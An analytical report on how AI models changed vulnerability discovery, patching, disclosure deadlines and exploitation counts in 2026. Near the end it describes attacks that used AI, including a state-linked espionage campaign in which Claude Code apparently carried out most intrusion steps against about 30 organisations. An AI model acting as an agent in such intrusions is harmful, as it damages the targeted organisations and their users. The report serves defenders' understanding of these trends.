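Software makers published many more serious flaws when Glasswing began. Epoch AI counted high and critical CVEs from 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Publication often comes weeks or months after discovery, so Epoch AI expected the counts to grow further.

But spending on the search also rose. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Glasswing, and OpenAI's programme Daybreak added to the total. Epoch AI therefore says it is unclear how much better the new model is at finding flaws on the same budget.

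The published counts from Glasswing don't show whether the new model is better at finding flaws than an older one, because they don't compare the two on the same code with the same budget. For example, a company might spend $10,000 on a search with an old model and find 20 flaws, then spend $100,000 with a new one and find 100. The new model is much better if the old one would have found only 40 flaws with $100,000, but worse if it would have found 120.

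The Firefox figures have this weakness too, because nobody has published what Mozilla spent, in computing or staff time, on its searches with Claude Opus 4.6 and with Mythos Preview. However, Mythos Preview searched at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 went first and Mozilla fixed what it found, so in code that both models searched, Mythos Preview had to look for flaws that the older model had missed. The tenfold increase is therefore hard to explain by spending alone, but the figures do not show how much of it was due to the model.

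Tests that give models the same tasks suggest a real improvement. The security company XBOW had Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look for flaws in websites. When both had to work from the code alone, without testing the live site, Mythos Preview did substantially better, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. XBOW noted that GPT-5.5 costs much less to run and is probably the better choice for most purposes. The test is XBOW's own, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details of how it works.

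Epoch AI sees the model's practical advantage mainly in checking suspected flaws. Because Mythos Preview is good at building exploits, it can test whether a flaw is real before a person has to look at it, and it is better than earlier models at judging which flaws matter. Reducing false positives could save more labour than finding more flaws. In the later ledger figures, maintainers rated barely half the flaws high or critical, which suggests that the model's severity ratings still needed a lot of correction.

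In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier goes further than Epoch AI and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others judge. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he is an adviser to AISLE, whose research he has cited as his main evidence.

### AISLE's test of small models

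Soon after Glasswing began, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported how small, cheap models had done on flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. AISLE, whose product competes with Anthropic's tools, gave eight models the functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that contained the flaws to assess.

All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Only one model fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, though another came close. The models' ranking also changed from task to task. Fort concludes that success depends more on the system around the model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, than on the model itself.

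The main objection to AISLE's experiments is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search. Mythos Preview started with a whole program and a general request to find a vulnerability, while the small models received the vulnerable function. AISLE's question about the OpenBSD code also pointed to the kind of arithmetic error involved. Fort says the experiments do not test whether small models can search a large program on their own, but many people who cited them left this out.

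Another security company, Semgrep, gave models less help and got the opposite result. When it directed models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to the files containing the two flaws and let them use various tools, none identified either flaw in any trial. They mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function. AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models by building a system that narrows their search, but it made no such claim for the OpenBSD flaw. The contrast between the two companies' results supports Fort's point that the surrounding system matters, but it also means that a small model on its own is no substitute for Mythos Preview.

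After a reader's challenge, AISLE tested six of the models on the FreeBSD function before and after the patch, running each model three times on each version. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed version but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched one, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms at close to this rate would make a wide search useless without further checks. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten but also flagged two thirds of the sound functions would leave someone to sort ten real flaws from about 6,660 false ones. A patched function resembles a flawed one more closely than most code does, so the rate in an ordinary search should be lower. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms, or 50 for each real flaw.

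AISLE's record on live software is stronger evidence than its test. By April the company had found more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including all 12 in a single security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It began this work in mid-2025, long before Mythos Preview existed, so a well-built system could already find serious flaws in heavily searched code with the models available then. AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and does not say how many of the 180 a small model could have found.

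## Maintainers' and vendors' records of fixing

Anthropic and AISLE look for flaws mostly in other people's code, so someone else usually has to fix what they find. How quickly that happens depends heavily on who owns the code. During 2026, some large vendors multiplied the number of patches they released, while some volunteer maintainers asked finders to slow down.

### Microsoft's monthly releases

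Microsoft releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Before June 2026, it fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month, according to Dontje. In the table below, the June count comes from the security company Rapid7 (2026), July's from Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), August's from Cybersecurity News (2026) and September's from CyberScoop. The last two counts come from Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026).

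| Release | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| Average before June | about 100 |
| June | 200 |
| July | 621 |
| August | 394 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,094 |

*Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that by November Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 vulnerabilities that year. Almost 90% of those fixes came in the five releases from July onwards. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws, but this does not show how many of the patches AI wrote.

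The totals depend on what people count. Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, gives a higher November figure and calls it a record, although it is below Otto's figure for October. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, counts about 1,090 for November and asks whether the exact number still matters. The usual totals also leave out flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser and in Chromium, the open-source code Edge is built on. Rapid7 counted 360 browser flaws in June, roughly ten times the normal number, and the Zero Day Initiative counted about 480 in July. Including the browser flaws would raise July's total to about 1,100. These differences in counting can change a month's total by hundreds, but they don't explain a tenfold rise.

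Microsoft's fixing rate, the μ of the queueing models, has clearly risen within months. It is harder to tell whether it has risen enough, because the releases don't show how long Microsoft had known about each flaw or how many known flaws are still waiting. If the company now finds 2,000 flaws a month, its backlog is growing even at the new pace. Most of the fixes are for less dangerous flaws. Krebs counts 63 critical ones in November, about 6% of the total, and 535 that let an attacker gain greater privileges on a machine.

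A patch finished on a random day waits about two weeks, on average, for the next monthly release, and faster coding cannot remove that delay. Other companies also have to keep up. Cisco Talos gets advance details of some Microsoft flaws so it can write rules to detect attacks on them, and Dontje reports that Talos has had to invest more to finish those rules in time.

Anthropic wrote in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, but the Zero Day Initiative's monthly count of Adobe flaws rose only from 88 in July to 110 in November. Dontje judged in October that large vendors could handle the pressure for now, while open-source projects were "getting flooded".

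### Why owners fix faster than outsiders

Smaller companies can also fix their own code quickly. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security patched 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic doesn't give the number of customers or the number of flaws the tool found, so it is impossible to work out what share they fixed.

Outsiders have to do several jobs that an owner can skip or shorten. For an open-source finding, Anthropic or one of its partner firms normally reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainers then repeat much of this work because they have no reason to trust a stranger's report. They may disagree about the severity or want a different fix, and each question can take days to settle. Finally, the two sides have to agree on when to publish.

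Suppose instead that a photo-sharing company finds a similar flaw in image-handling code that only it uses. Its engineers know what the code is supposed to do and already have a system for testing it. A manager can take two of them off other work for the afternoon. They put the fix on the company's own servers, so nobody else has to install anything.

A company that owns its code also controls how fast findings arrive. If a scan turns up 300 flaws and the team can fix 50 a month, the company can stop scanning until the team catches up. A volunteer project cannot stop strangers from scanning its code. Anthropic's OSS Scanner gives maintainers some of this control, but they still have to find the time to deal with the results.

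### Poor reports, bounties and new rules

Volunteer maintainers were short of time before the large AI campaigns began. Anthropic wrote in May that maintainers had been facing "a deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports". Some asked the company to slow down, saying they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's two-week average for fixing serious flaws covers only the flaws that maintainers have patched, so it is consistent with what they said. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports.

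Language models made bad reports easy to write, and bug bounties (cash rewards for reporting vulnerabilities) gave people a reason to send them. For example, if a project pays $500 for each confirmed vulnerability, someone could spend an hour generating 20 reports, one of which is real, and earn $500. At half an hour per report, the maintainers would spend ten hours checking them to learn of one flaw.

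The curl project ended its cash rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove that incentive. Skilled researchers might have stopped reporting too, but curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by November that year, so plenty of people were still willing to report flaws without payment.

Projects also changed their rules on what counts as a vulnerability and who should hear about it. curl raised its threshold for what counts, so lesser problems no longer go through the slow, private process. The Linux kernel project tells people to treat bugs found with AI as public. According to Dontje, some projects keep reports within a trusted group that works on patches together, while others share them with the whole community to get immediate help. Sharing a report brings in more people to write and check a fix, but attackers can also read it.

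Better models have mostly changed what maintainers complain about in AI-generated reports, rather than ending the complaints. Most of curl's OSS Scanner reports, for example, described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. A correct report of a trivial bug still leaves a maintainer something to fix, whereas a nonsensical one can be rejected in minutes.

### Record activity in the Linux kernel

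Linux has one of the fullest public records of how developers handle this work. Developers call each recorded change a commit. Each new version of the kernel begins with a merge window of about two weeks, when Torvalds accepts new features and other large changes. Weekly release candidates follow, labelled rc1, rc2 and so on, and after rc1 they should contain mainly fixes.

The merge window for Linux 7.4 was the busiest on record, with 19,671 commits by the news site Phoronix's count, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). *The rest of the 7.2 merge window* reports 13,412 for version 7.2 in June, and Corbet's *The rest of the 6.14 merge window* (2025) lists between 12,115 and 13,342 for versions 6.8 to 6.13. The 7.2 figure excludes merge commits, which only join separate lines of work. Phoronix may have included them, so the increase since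 June could be smaller than the 47% these figures imply.

These counts include all changes, even new features and support for new hardware, so they are weak evidence about security. Developers had another reason to hurry. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that people expect 7.4 to be the next long-term version, which maintainers support for years.

Nobody knows how much of the increase comes from AI. The kernel project asks contributors to tag machine-assisted patches, but Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, found in September that nobody had published the number of tagged patches. Torvalds joked that week that everyone would blame AI for a large release candidate "whether that's really the cause or not".

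AI can also prompt a fix without writing it. In August, the Linux kernel release candidate 7.2-rc7 contained more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors, far more than usual that late in the release cycle. According to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*, people write the fixes and send them through the normal review.

### Whether the flood has peaked

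On 8 November, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that AI fixes had driven much of that release candidate. Alexei Starovoitov maintains bpf, the part of the kernel that lets small programs run safely inside it. According to Torvalds, Starovoitov said that bpf fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. He wrote that the situation "may" be starting to change, but advised readers not to expect it soon.

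Some coverage went further than Torvalds did. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes The Register as reporting that the worst might be over. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* credits bpf with more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But Torvalds did not write that AI produced the bpf fixes, or that they removed vulnerabilities. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) also notes that he did not identify which patches came from AI.

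Some of the changes in the list attached to his message repair memory errors, which can be vulnerabilities, while others correct spelling mistakes or make the mute light work on a particular laptop. Starovoitov contributed 40 changes, 12 of which only altered tests. If he counted every change as a fix, a report that led to one repair and one test would count as two fixes, and bpf's backlog might be shrinking more slowly than his claim suggests.

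There was little evidence of a peak over the next three weeks. *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* (González, 2026) reports that Torvalds called 7.4-rc4 "huge", with small fixes everywhere. The next candidate was also large, and *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released* (sk, 2026) mentions AI-related fixes to error paths, the code that runs when something goes wrong. *Megjelent a Linux 7.4-rc5* (lacyc3, 2026) reports that Torvalds was growing tired of such large candidates late in the cycle and would judge incoming code more strictly. He objected mainly to trivial fixes for old problems, which he thought could wait for the next merge window.

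Reviewers were also under strain. Days after Torvalds's hopeful message, Lorenzo Stoakes stepped back from reviewing changes to the kernel's memory management, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He complained that there were too few reviewers, and that poor AI patches made up "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". He meant patches in general, but security fixes for that part of the kernel need competent reviewers too. If half of all patches are poor, and rejecting one takes as long as accepting a good one, reviewers spend half their reviewing time on patches that never reach users.

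Starovoitov's and Stoakes's accounts are compatible, because Starovoitov writes many of the fixes for the code he maintains, while Stoakes was describing patches that other people sent him. AI can save hours of work in writing a patch, but someone who understands the code still has to read the patch. Even a project with as many developers as Linux can therefore run short of reviewers, and most open-source projects have far fewer people.

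### Fixes that have not reached a release

A flaw can remain in the software people use after maintainers have fixed it in the code. Developers usually make a change first in the main branch, the copy of the code they are working on, while users run a release made from an earlier state of that code. The fix reaches users only when the maintainers publish a new release containing it or backport it to an older version they still support.

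In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, of Orca Security, says he has found thousands of cases where this last step never happened, including in well-known projects. The maintainers usually knew that they were fixing a vulnerability. But only they know which versions they still support, so much of the work is manual, and small teams tend to put new features first. Some teams had set up automatic backporting but never used it, or used it even though it did not work properly. Nisimi's count may include versions that few people run, so it is a poor guide to how many users are at risk.

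In the image library example, suppose the maintainers add their fix to the main branch on 1 April and release it for version 3 on 20 April. They forget version 2, which several phone makers still use. From 1 April, anyone can read the fix and learn about the flaw. Users of version 3 have nothing to install for 19 days, and users of version 2 remain exposed until someone notices the omission. A record of when the maintainers wrote the fix would make them look faster than they were for any of these users.

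Finding such gaps used to take someone who knew the project well enough to recognise the important changes and check them against each release. Bressers considers the search very easy now. The code history is public, so attackers and defenders can both search it. An attacker needs only one gap in software that a target uses. Maintainers can close every gap they find, and can have an AI tool check each security fix against all supported versions before they announce it. A hospital that discovers a gap usually has to wait for the maintainers or its supplier to fix it.

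Outsiders normally can't see a fix to closed-source software until the fix is released, and then they see only a change in the finished program. Open-source projects reveal more, and earlier. Childs considers AI better at working backwards from closed-source patches than at finding and exploiting new flaws in closed-source software.

More fixes also mean more backporting. A project that fixes 20 flaws a month and supports three older versions could need up to 60 backports a month. Judging by the backporting benchmark, AI could write many of them, but the maintainers would still have to check them and publish three extra releases.

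### Changing the 90-day convention

Dontje reports that some people now question whether coordinated disclosure with a 90-day deadline can keep up with the pace at which flaws are found. Project Zero and Anthropic are already moving towards 30 days for many of them, which will affect vendors and volunteers differently.

Shorter deadlines fit badly with monthly releases. If someone had reported a flaw to Microsoft on 9 September 2026 with a 30-day deadline, it would have become public on 9 October, four days before the October release. To meet the deadline, Microsoft would have had to publish a separate patch, which customers would have had to install outside their normal schedule. Anthropic advises software makers to shorten their patch cycles.

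For volunteers, the number of reports matters as much as the deadline. A team that can fix ten flaws a month and receives 30 reports on the same day could fix all of them before publication if it had 90 days. With 30 days, it would fix ten, and the other 20 would become public without a patch. If deadline pressure made the team work 50% faster, 15 would still be unpatched.

The finder could instead send ten reports a month, and the team would meet the 30-day deadline every time. Maintainers who ask for slower disclosure want something like this. The last ten flaws would get their patches after about 90 days, as they would have under the old deadline, and the maintainers would not know about them for the first 60.

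## Counts of flaws exploited in the wild

Publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as owners, so the large number of patches and notices in 2026 could have led to more or faster attacks. Several organisations count the flaws that attackers use in the wild, meaning against real targets. By their counts, exploitation grew in 2026, but more slowly than the number of published flaws. Their figures for how fast attackers act range from a week before the patch to 80 days after publication, mainly because the organisations measure different things.

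### The rise in published flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning and lists 48,150 for all of 2025. The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which come from the CVE programme's records, add up to 109,348 by 5 December. Most of the increase came late in the year.

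| Published CVEs | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 11,913 | 14,615 | 23% |
| April–June | 11,677 | 20,288 | 74% |
| July–September | 11,535 | 36,930 | 220% |
| October–November | 7,244 | 34,224 | 372% |

In February, FIRST, an association of incident responders, forecast about 60,000 CVEs for 2026, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported. If December matches November, the year will end with about 123,000.

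*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI. Other causes add to the total, including organisations clearing their backlogs and a growing number of advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). The Linux kernel team also gives CVE numbers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, because "any bug could be a security bug" (jericho.blog, *what do 2025 cve numbers mean an intro*, 2026). But the kernel team was already doing this in 2025, and slow changes in reporting are unlikely to explain a total that more than quadrupled by the autumn.

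The additional flaws include serious ones. In October 2026, half of the new CVEs had a high or critical severity rating, compared with 41% in October 2025. The organisations that assign CVE numbers supply most of these ratings themselves, so some may be too high.

### The rise in exploited flaws

In Cisco Talos's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, Rosendahl (2026) reports that CVEs rose by 105% and CISA's KEV list by 37% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. He considers the 37% rise less dramatic than it sounds because the list had already grown by 30% the year before.

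VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is broader than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of the year, whatever their age. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of them against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

Google's threat intelligence group has a much shorter list, with 141 exploited flaws recorded between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The table below compares each list's growth with the growth in published flaws. For Google's list, the published totals are Epoch AI's monthly figures.

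| List | Periods compared | Exploited flaws | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | January–September 2026 with the same months of 2025 | +37% | +105% |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | +10% | +45% |
| Google | Monthly average for January–August 2026 with that for 2025 | +67% | +79% |

By Google's count, the number of exploited flaws grew almost as fast as the number published. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose even faster, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month. These figures are the best evidence that the surge in discovery has come with more exploitation of dangerous flaws. VulnCheck's increase is smaller partly because its figures stop in June, before most of the year's new flaws appeared.

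Google also found that attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 6.6 n-days a month, up from 2.6. N-days therefore account for a little over half of the overall increase, though the monthly averages are rounded. Google's researchers say attackers may be using language models to turn patches and public notices into exploits more quickly.

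Some reports instead emphasise the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones. VulnCheck's ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A falling ratio does not mean that owners are safer. If publishers announce 100 flaws and attackers start using two, the ratio is 2%. If publishers then announce 300 and attackers start using three, the ratio falls to 1%, but owners face 50% more newly exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public tracking site, has a policy of not dividing one count by the other, partly because the CVE programme now lets more organisations assign numbers to flaws.

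The ratio is still useful to a technician deciding what to patch first. By October, attackers had used only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release, according to Dontje. That number may grow, because only about 39% of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data come under attack within a month of publication. If Microsoft's flaws follow that pattern, attackers will eventually use about eight of them, which is still less than 1%.

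There is little evidence from the autumn, when publication was highest. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025. Cornelißen reports 1,363 additions to VulnCheck's list by mid-November. If that is right, the list has grown more than twice as fast since June as it did before. However, Zero Day Clock, which merges VulnCheck's list with CISA's and several others, had only 674 entries for the first eight months. For both figures to be right, VulnCheck would have had to add almost 700 flaws in about ten weeks. CISA's list shows no comparable jump, so the 1,363 may be based on a different definition.

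### Flaws that AI helped to find

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which Garrity considers close to the 1.4% for all flaws. VulnCheck's Garrity drew the 1,061 flaws from his own record of CVEs credited to Anthropic and a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Flaws found with AI might be exploited more often if they particularly interest attackers, or less often if researchers report them and maintainers patch them first. Garrity sees no sign that they are inherently more likely to be exploited.

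The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of one group of AI-found flaws that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to the list in six months, including some published years ago, divided by the number of new CVEs. A closer comparison is the share of flaws published in 2025 that attackers had used by the end of that year. VulnCheck counted 422 out of more than 40,000, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop. Because the 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.8% and 2.2%. AI-found flaws could therefore be no more likely to be exploited than others, or about twice as likely.

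In Google's data, AI-found flaws appear more serious on average. Half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low-risk, compared with 69% of the others. Its researchers attribute this largely to companies pointing AI agents at important infrastructure and sensitive boundaries between users. They also warn that public records miss many AI-found flaws, since CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE number.

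An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more did so within a week. AI helped the people who reported the flaw, but the attackers may have worked from the notice without AI.

### Whether attacks come sooner

VulnCheck's figures seem mixed on whether attacks are getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which suggests faster attacks. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, which also appear to cover half a year each.

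The company's counts by age help to explain this. VulnCheck does not label the earlier set, but it matches the company's percentages for 2025.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, average per half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 128 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 40 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 114 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 46 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
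| More than 2 years after | 114 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

Attackers used about 38% of the exploited flaws within a month of publication in 2025, and about 39% in 2026. The median fell because flaws between one and twelve months old made up more of the list, and flaws over two years old made up less. The lower median is therefore weak evidence about the first days after a patch, when owners have the least time to react.

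One row does suggest faster use of published flaws. The number first exploited between one and 31 days after publication rose from 40 to 75 per half-year. Publishers also announced about 46% more flaws than in an average half of 2025, so the number would have risen to about 58 even if each flaw had carried the same risk as before, which explains roughly half of the increase. The rest could come from attackers working faster from public notices, perhaps with AI, or from better detection.

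A surge in new flaws can also lower the median age without making any attacker faster. Suppose attackers normally start using 100 flaws less than a year old and 100 older ones each year. If publishers announce twice as many flaws and attackers treat each one as before, they will start using 200 newer flaws and still only 100 older ones. Newer flaws would then make up two thirds of the list instead of half, which would lower the median age. As the large 2026 group ages, the median could rise again for the same reason.

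### Why times to exploit disagree

Other companies report much shorter times. The best-known figure is a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, reported by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The minus sign means that exploitation came before a patch was available, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* bases its metrics on Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, so the figure cannot reflect the much stronger models released in 2026.

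More recently, Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity from July to September 2026. On average, attackers used them three days after disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation came within the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdStrike, another security company, measures from when someone publishes a working demonstration of a flaw. It found that 88% of attacks on such flaws began within 48 hours (Cornelißen).

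| Company | The clock starts at | Flaws covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | All flaws added to its list in the first half of 2026 | Median 80 days |
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | Exploited flaws from 2025 | Mean −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Public disclosure | 43 high and critical flaws, third quarter of 2026 | Mean 3 days |
| CrowdStrike | Publication of a demonstration | Flaws with a public demonstration | 88% within 48 hours |

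All four results could be correct. A made-up example shows how much the choice of average matters. Suppose five flaws have times to exploit of −60, −5, 1, 4 and 25 days, where a negative number means attackers used the flaw before the patch came out. The mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's, but the median, or middle value, is 1 day. Attackers used three of the five flaws only after the patch, but the single attack 60 days before it makes the mean negative.

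| Change to the set | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7 days | 1 day |
| Start the clock at publication, ten days before each patch | 3 days | 11 days |
| Leave out attacks that came before the patch | 10 days | 4 days |
| Add a sixth flaw, first used after 1,000 days | 161 days | 2.5 days |

Attacks that come before the patch require defences other than patching, such as keeping a vulnerable machine off the internet. Once a patch is out, the third row is a better guide than the overall mean to how much time the owner has. Installing every patch on the day of its release would prevent three of the five attacks in this set, even though the overall mean is negative.

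Old flaws account for much of the gap between VulnCheck's and Rapid7's figures. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days and a mean of 28.5 days from publication to CISA's KEV list in 2025. VulnCheck's median for its own list that year was 120 days. A single flaw listed three years after publication adds 11 days to the mean of a group of 100, so Rapid7's sample can have contained very few old flaws, whereas a quarter of VulnCheck's additions were more than two years old. Talos found that a third of the flaws added to CISA's list in 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier, so leaving out old flaws also leaves out much of what attackers use.

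Recent flaws create the opposite problem, because researchers cannot yet count the attacks that will start later. Suppose publishers announce a large group of flaws on 1 July. Attackers start using ten in the first week, another ten by the end of September, and 20 more over the next two years. Researchers counting in October would find that half of the exploited flaws came under attack within a week. Two years later, that share would be only a quarter. Rapid7's 71% may fall in the same way if attackers later start using other flaws from the same period.

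The end of the measurement, the date of the first attack, can be uncertain too. A flaw may be added to a KEV list weeks after that date, and investigators sometimes move the date back when they find older traces. Talos found that 29% of the 2026 flaws on CISA's list were added on the day they were published, two percentage points more than in 2025. VulnCheck, using the earliest evidence of exploitation, found that the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell by more than five points. Neither figure is strong evidence that attackers' use of zero-days changed. Google measured a moderate increase in that use.

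### Attacks that the counts miss

Lists of exploited flaws include only those for which someone noticed an attack and reported it. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report at least one flaw on VulnCheck's list. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first most often, with 70 flaws. A third of the flaws on the list were in website-management software such as WordPress. VulnCheck links a rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to security firms filing many more CVEs for WordPress add-ons, so better reporting can raise exploitation counts as well as publication counts. But a state that uses a zero-day against a few chosen targets may go unnoticed for years.

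The lists also count a flaw that attackers use against one company the same as one they use against 10,000. Among ransomware cases where the insurer-linked firm Beazley Security could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with an exploited external service doubled from 14% to 28% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The firm's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) also gives a 38% rise in reported ransomware incidents. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but attacks through vulnerabilities can evidently grow much faster than the number of flaws that attackers use.

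None of the lists records whether the attackers used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) states in its summary that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. The counts show that the pace has changed, but not that AI caused the change, because more published flaws, more attackers or better detection could each produce the same rise.

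Rapid7 found that 8% of the threat reports it tracked described AI playing an operational part in attacks. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) gives this as 8% of tracked incidents, but the two shares may differ because several reports can describe one incident and one report can cover many. Rapid7 concludes that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents. The true share could be higher, because investigators can seldom tell from an exploit whether a model helped to write it, and they rarely see the attacker's computer.

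Most of these organisations sell security products, though CISA does not. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, and its message that most flaws can wait makes that information more valuable. Rapid7 sells monitoring and help with reducing exposure, which look more urgent if attacks come within three days. Google sells threat intelligence and AI models. These interests may influence which figure a company puts in its headline, but they don't make the counts wrong.

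Even a complete count of exploited flaws would not show how many would have been exploited without AI. Suppose attackers would have exploited 300 flaws in a year without it. If AI helps defenders fix 60 of these in time and helps attackers exploit 60 that were not among the 300, the count is still 300, and AI seems to have made no difference.

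## Reports of individual attacks that used AI

Reports on individual attacks, unlike the lists of exploited flaws, can show that AI did a particular task, because investigators have sometimes recovered the attackers' code or watched them use a model. They rarely show how much AI helped, because nobody carried out the same attack without it.

### A criminal group's zero-day exploit

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent cybercriminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the check that follows a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, but only for attackers who already had a valid username and password.

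Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit, but its evidence is stronger for the exploit. The exploit's code contained tutorial-style explanations, an invented severity score and a textbook layout typical of language models. A person could still have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google also says the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which fuzzers and static analysis tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. That makes discovery by AI plausible, though skilled people find such mistakes too. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and the model they used remains unidentified.

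It is also unclear how dangerous the exploit was. Google worked with the tool's makers to fix the flaw, and writes that it "may have prevented" the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Google disrupted the operation before it caused damage. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the exploit.

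According to the same Google report, the North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws (n-days) and check exploits for them. Google believes this gave the group a larger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation on its own, according to the law firm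 Paul, Weiss.

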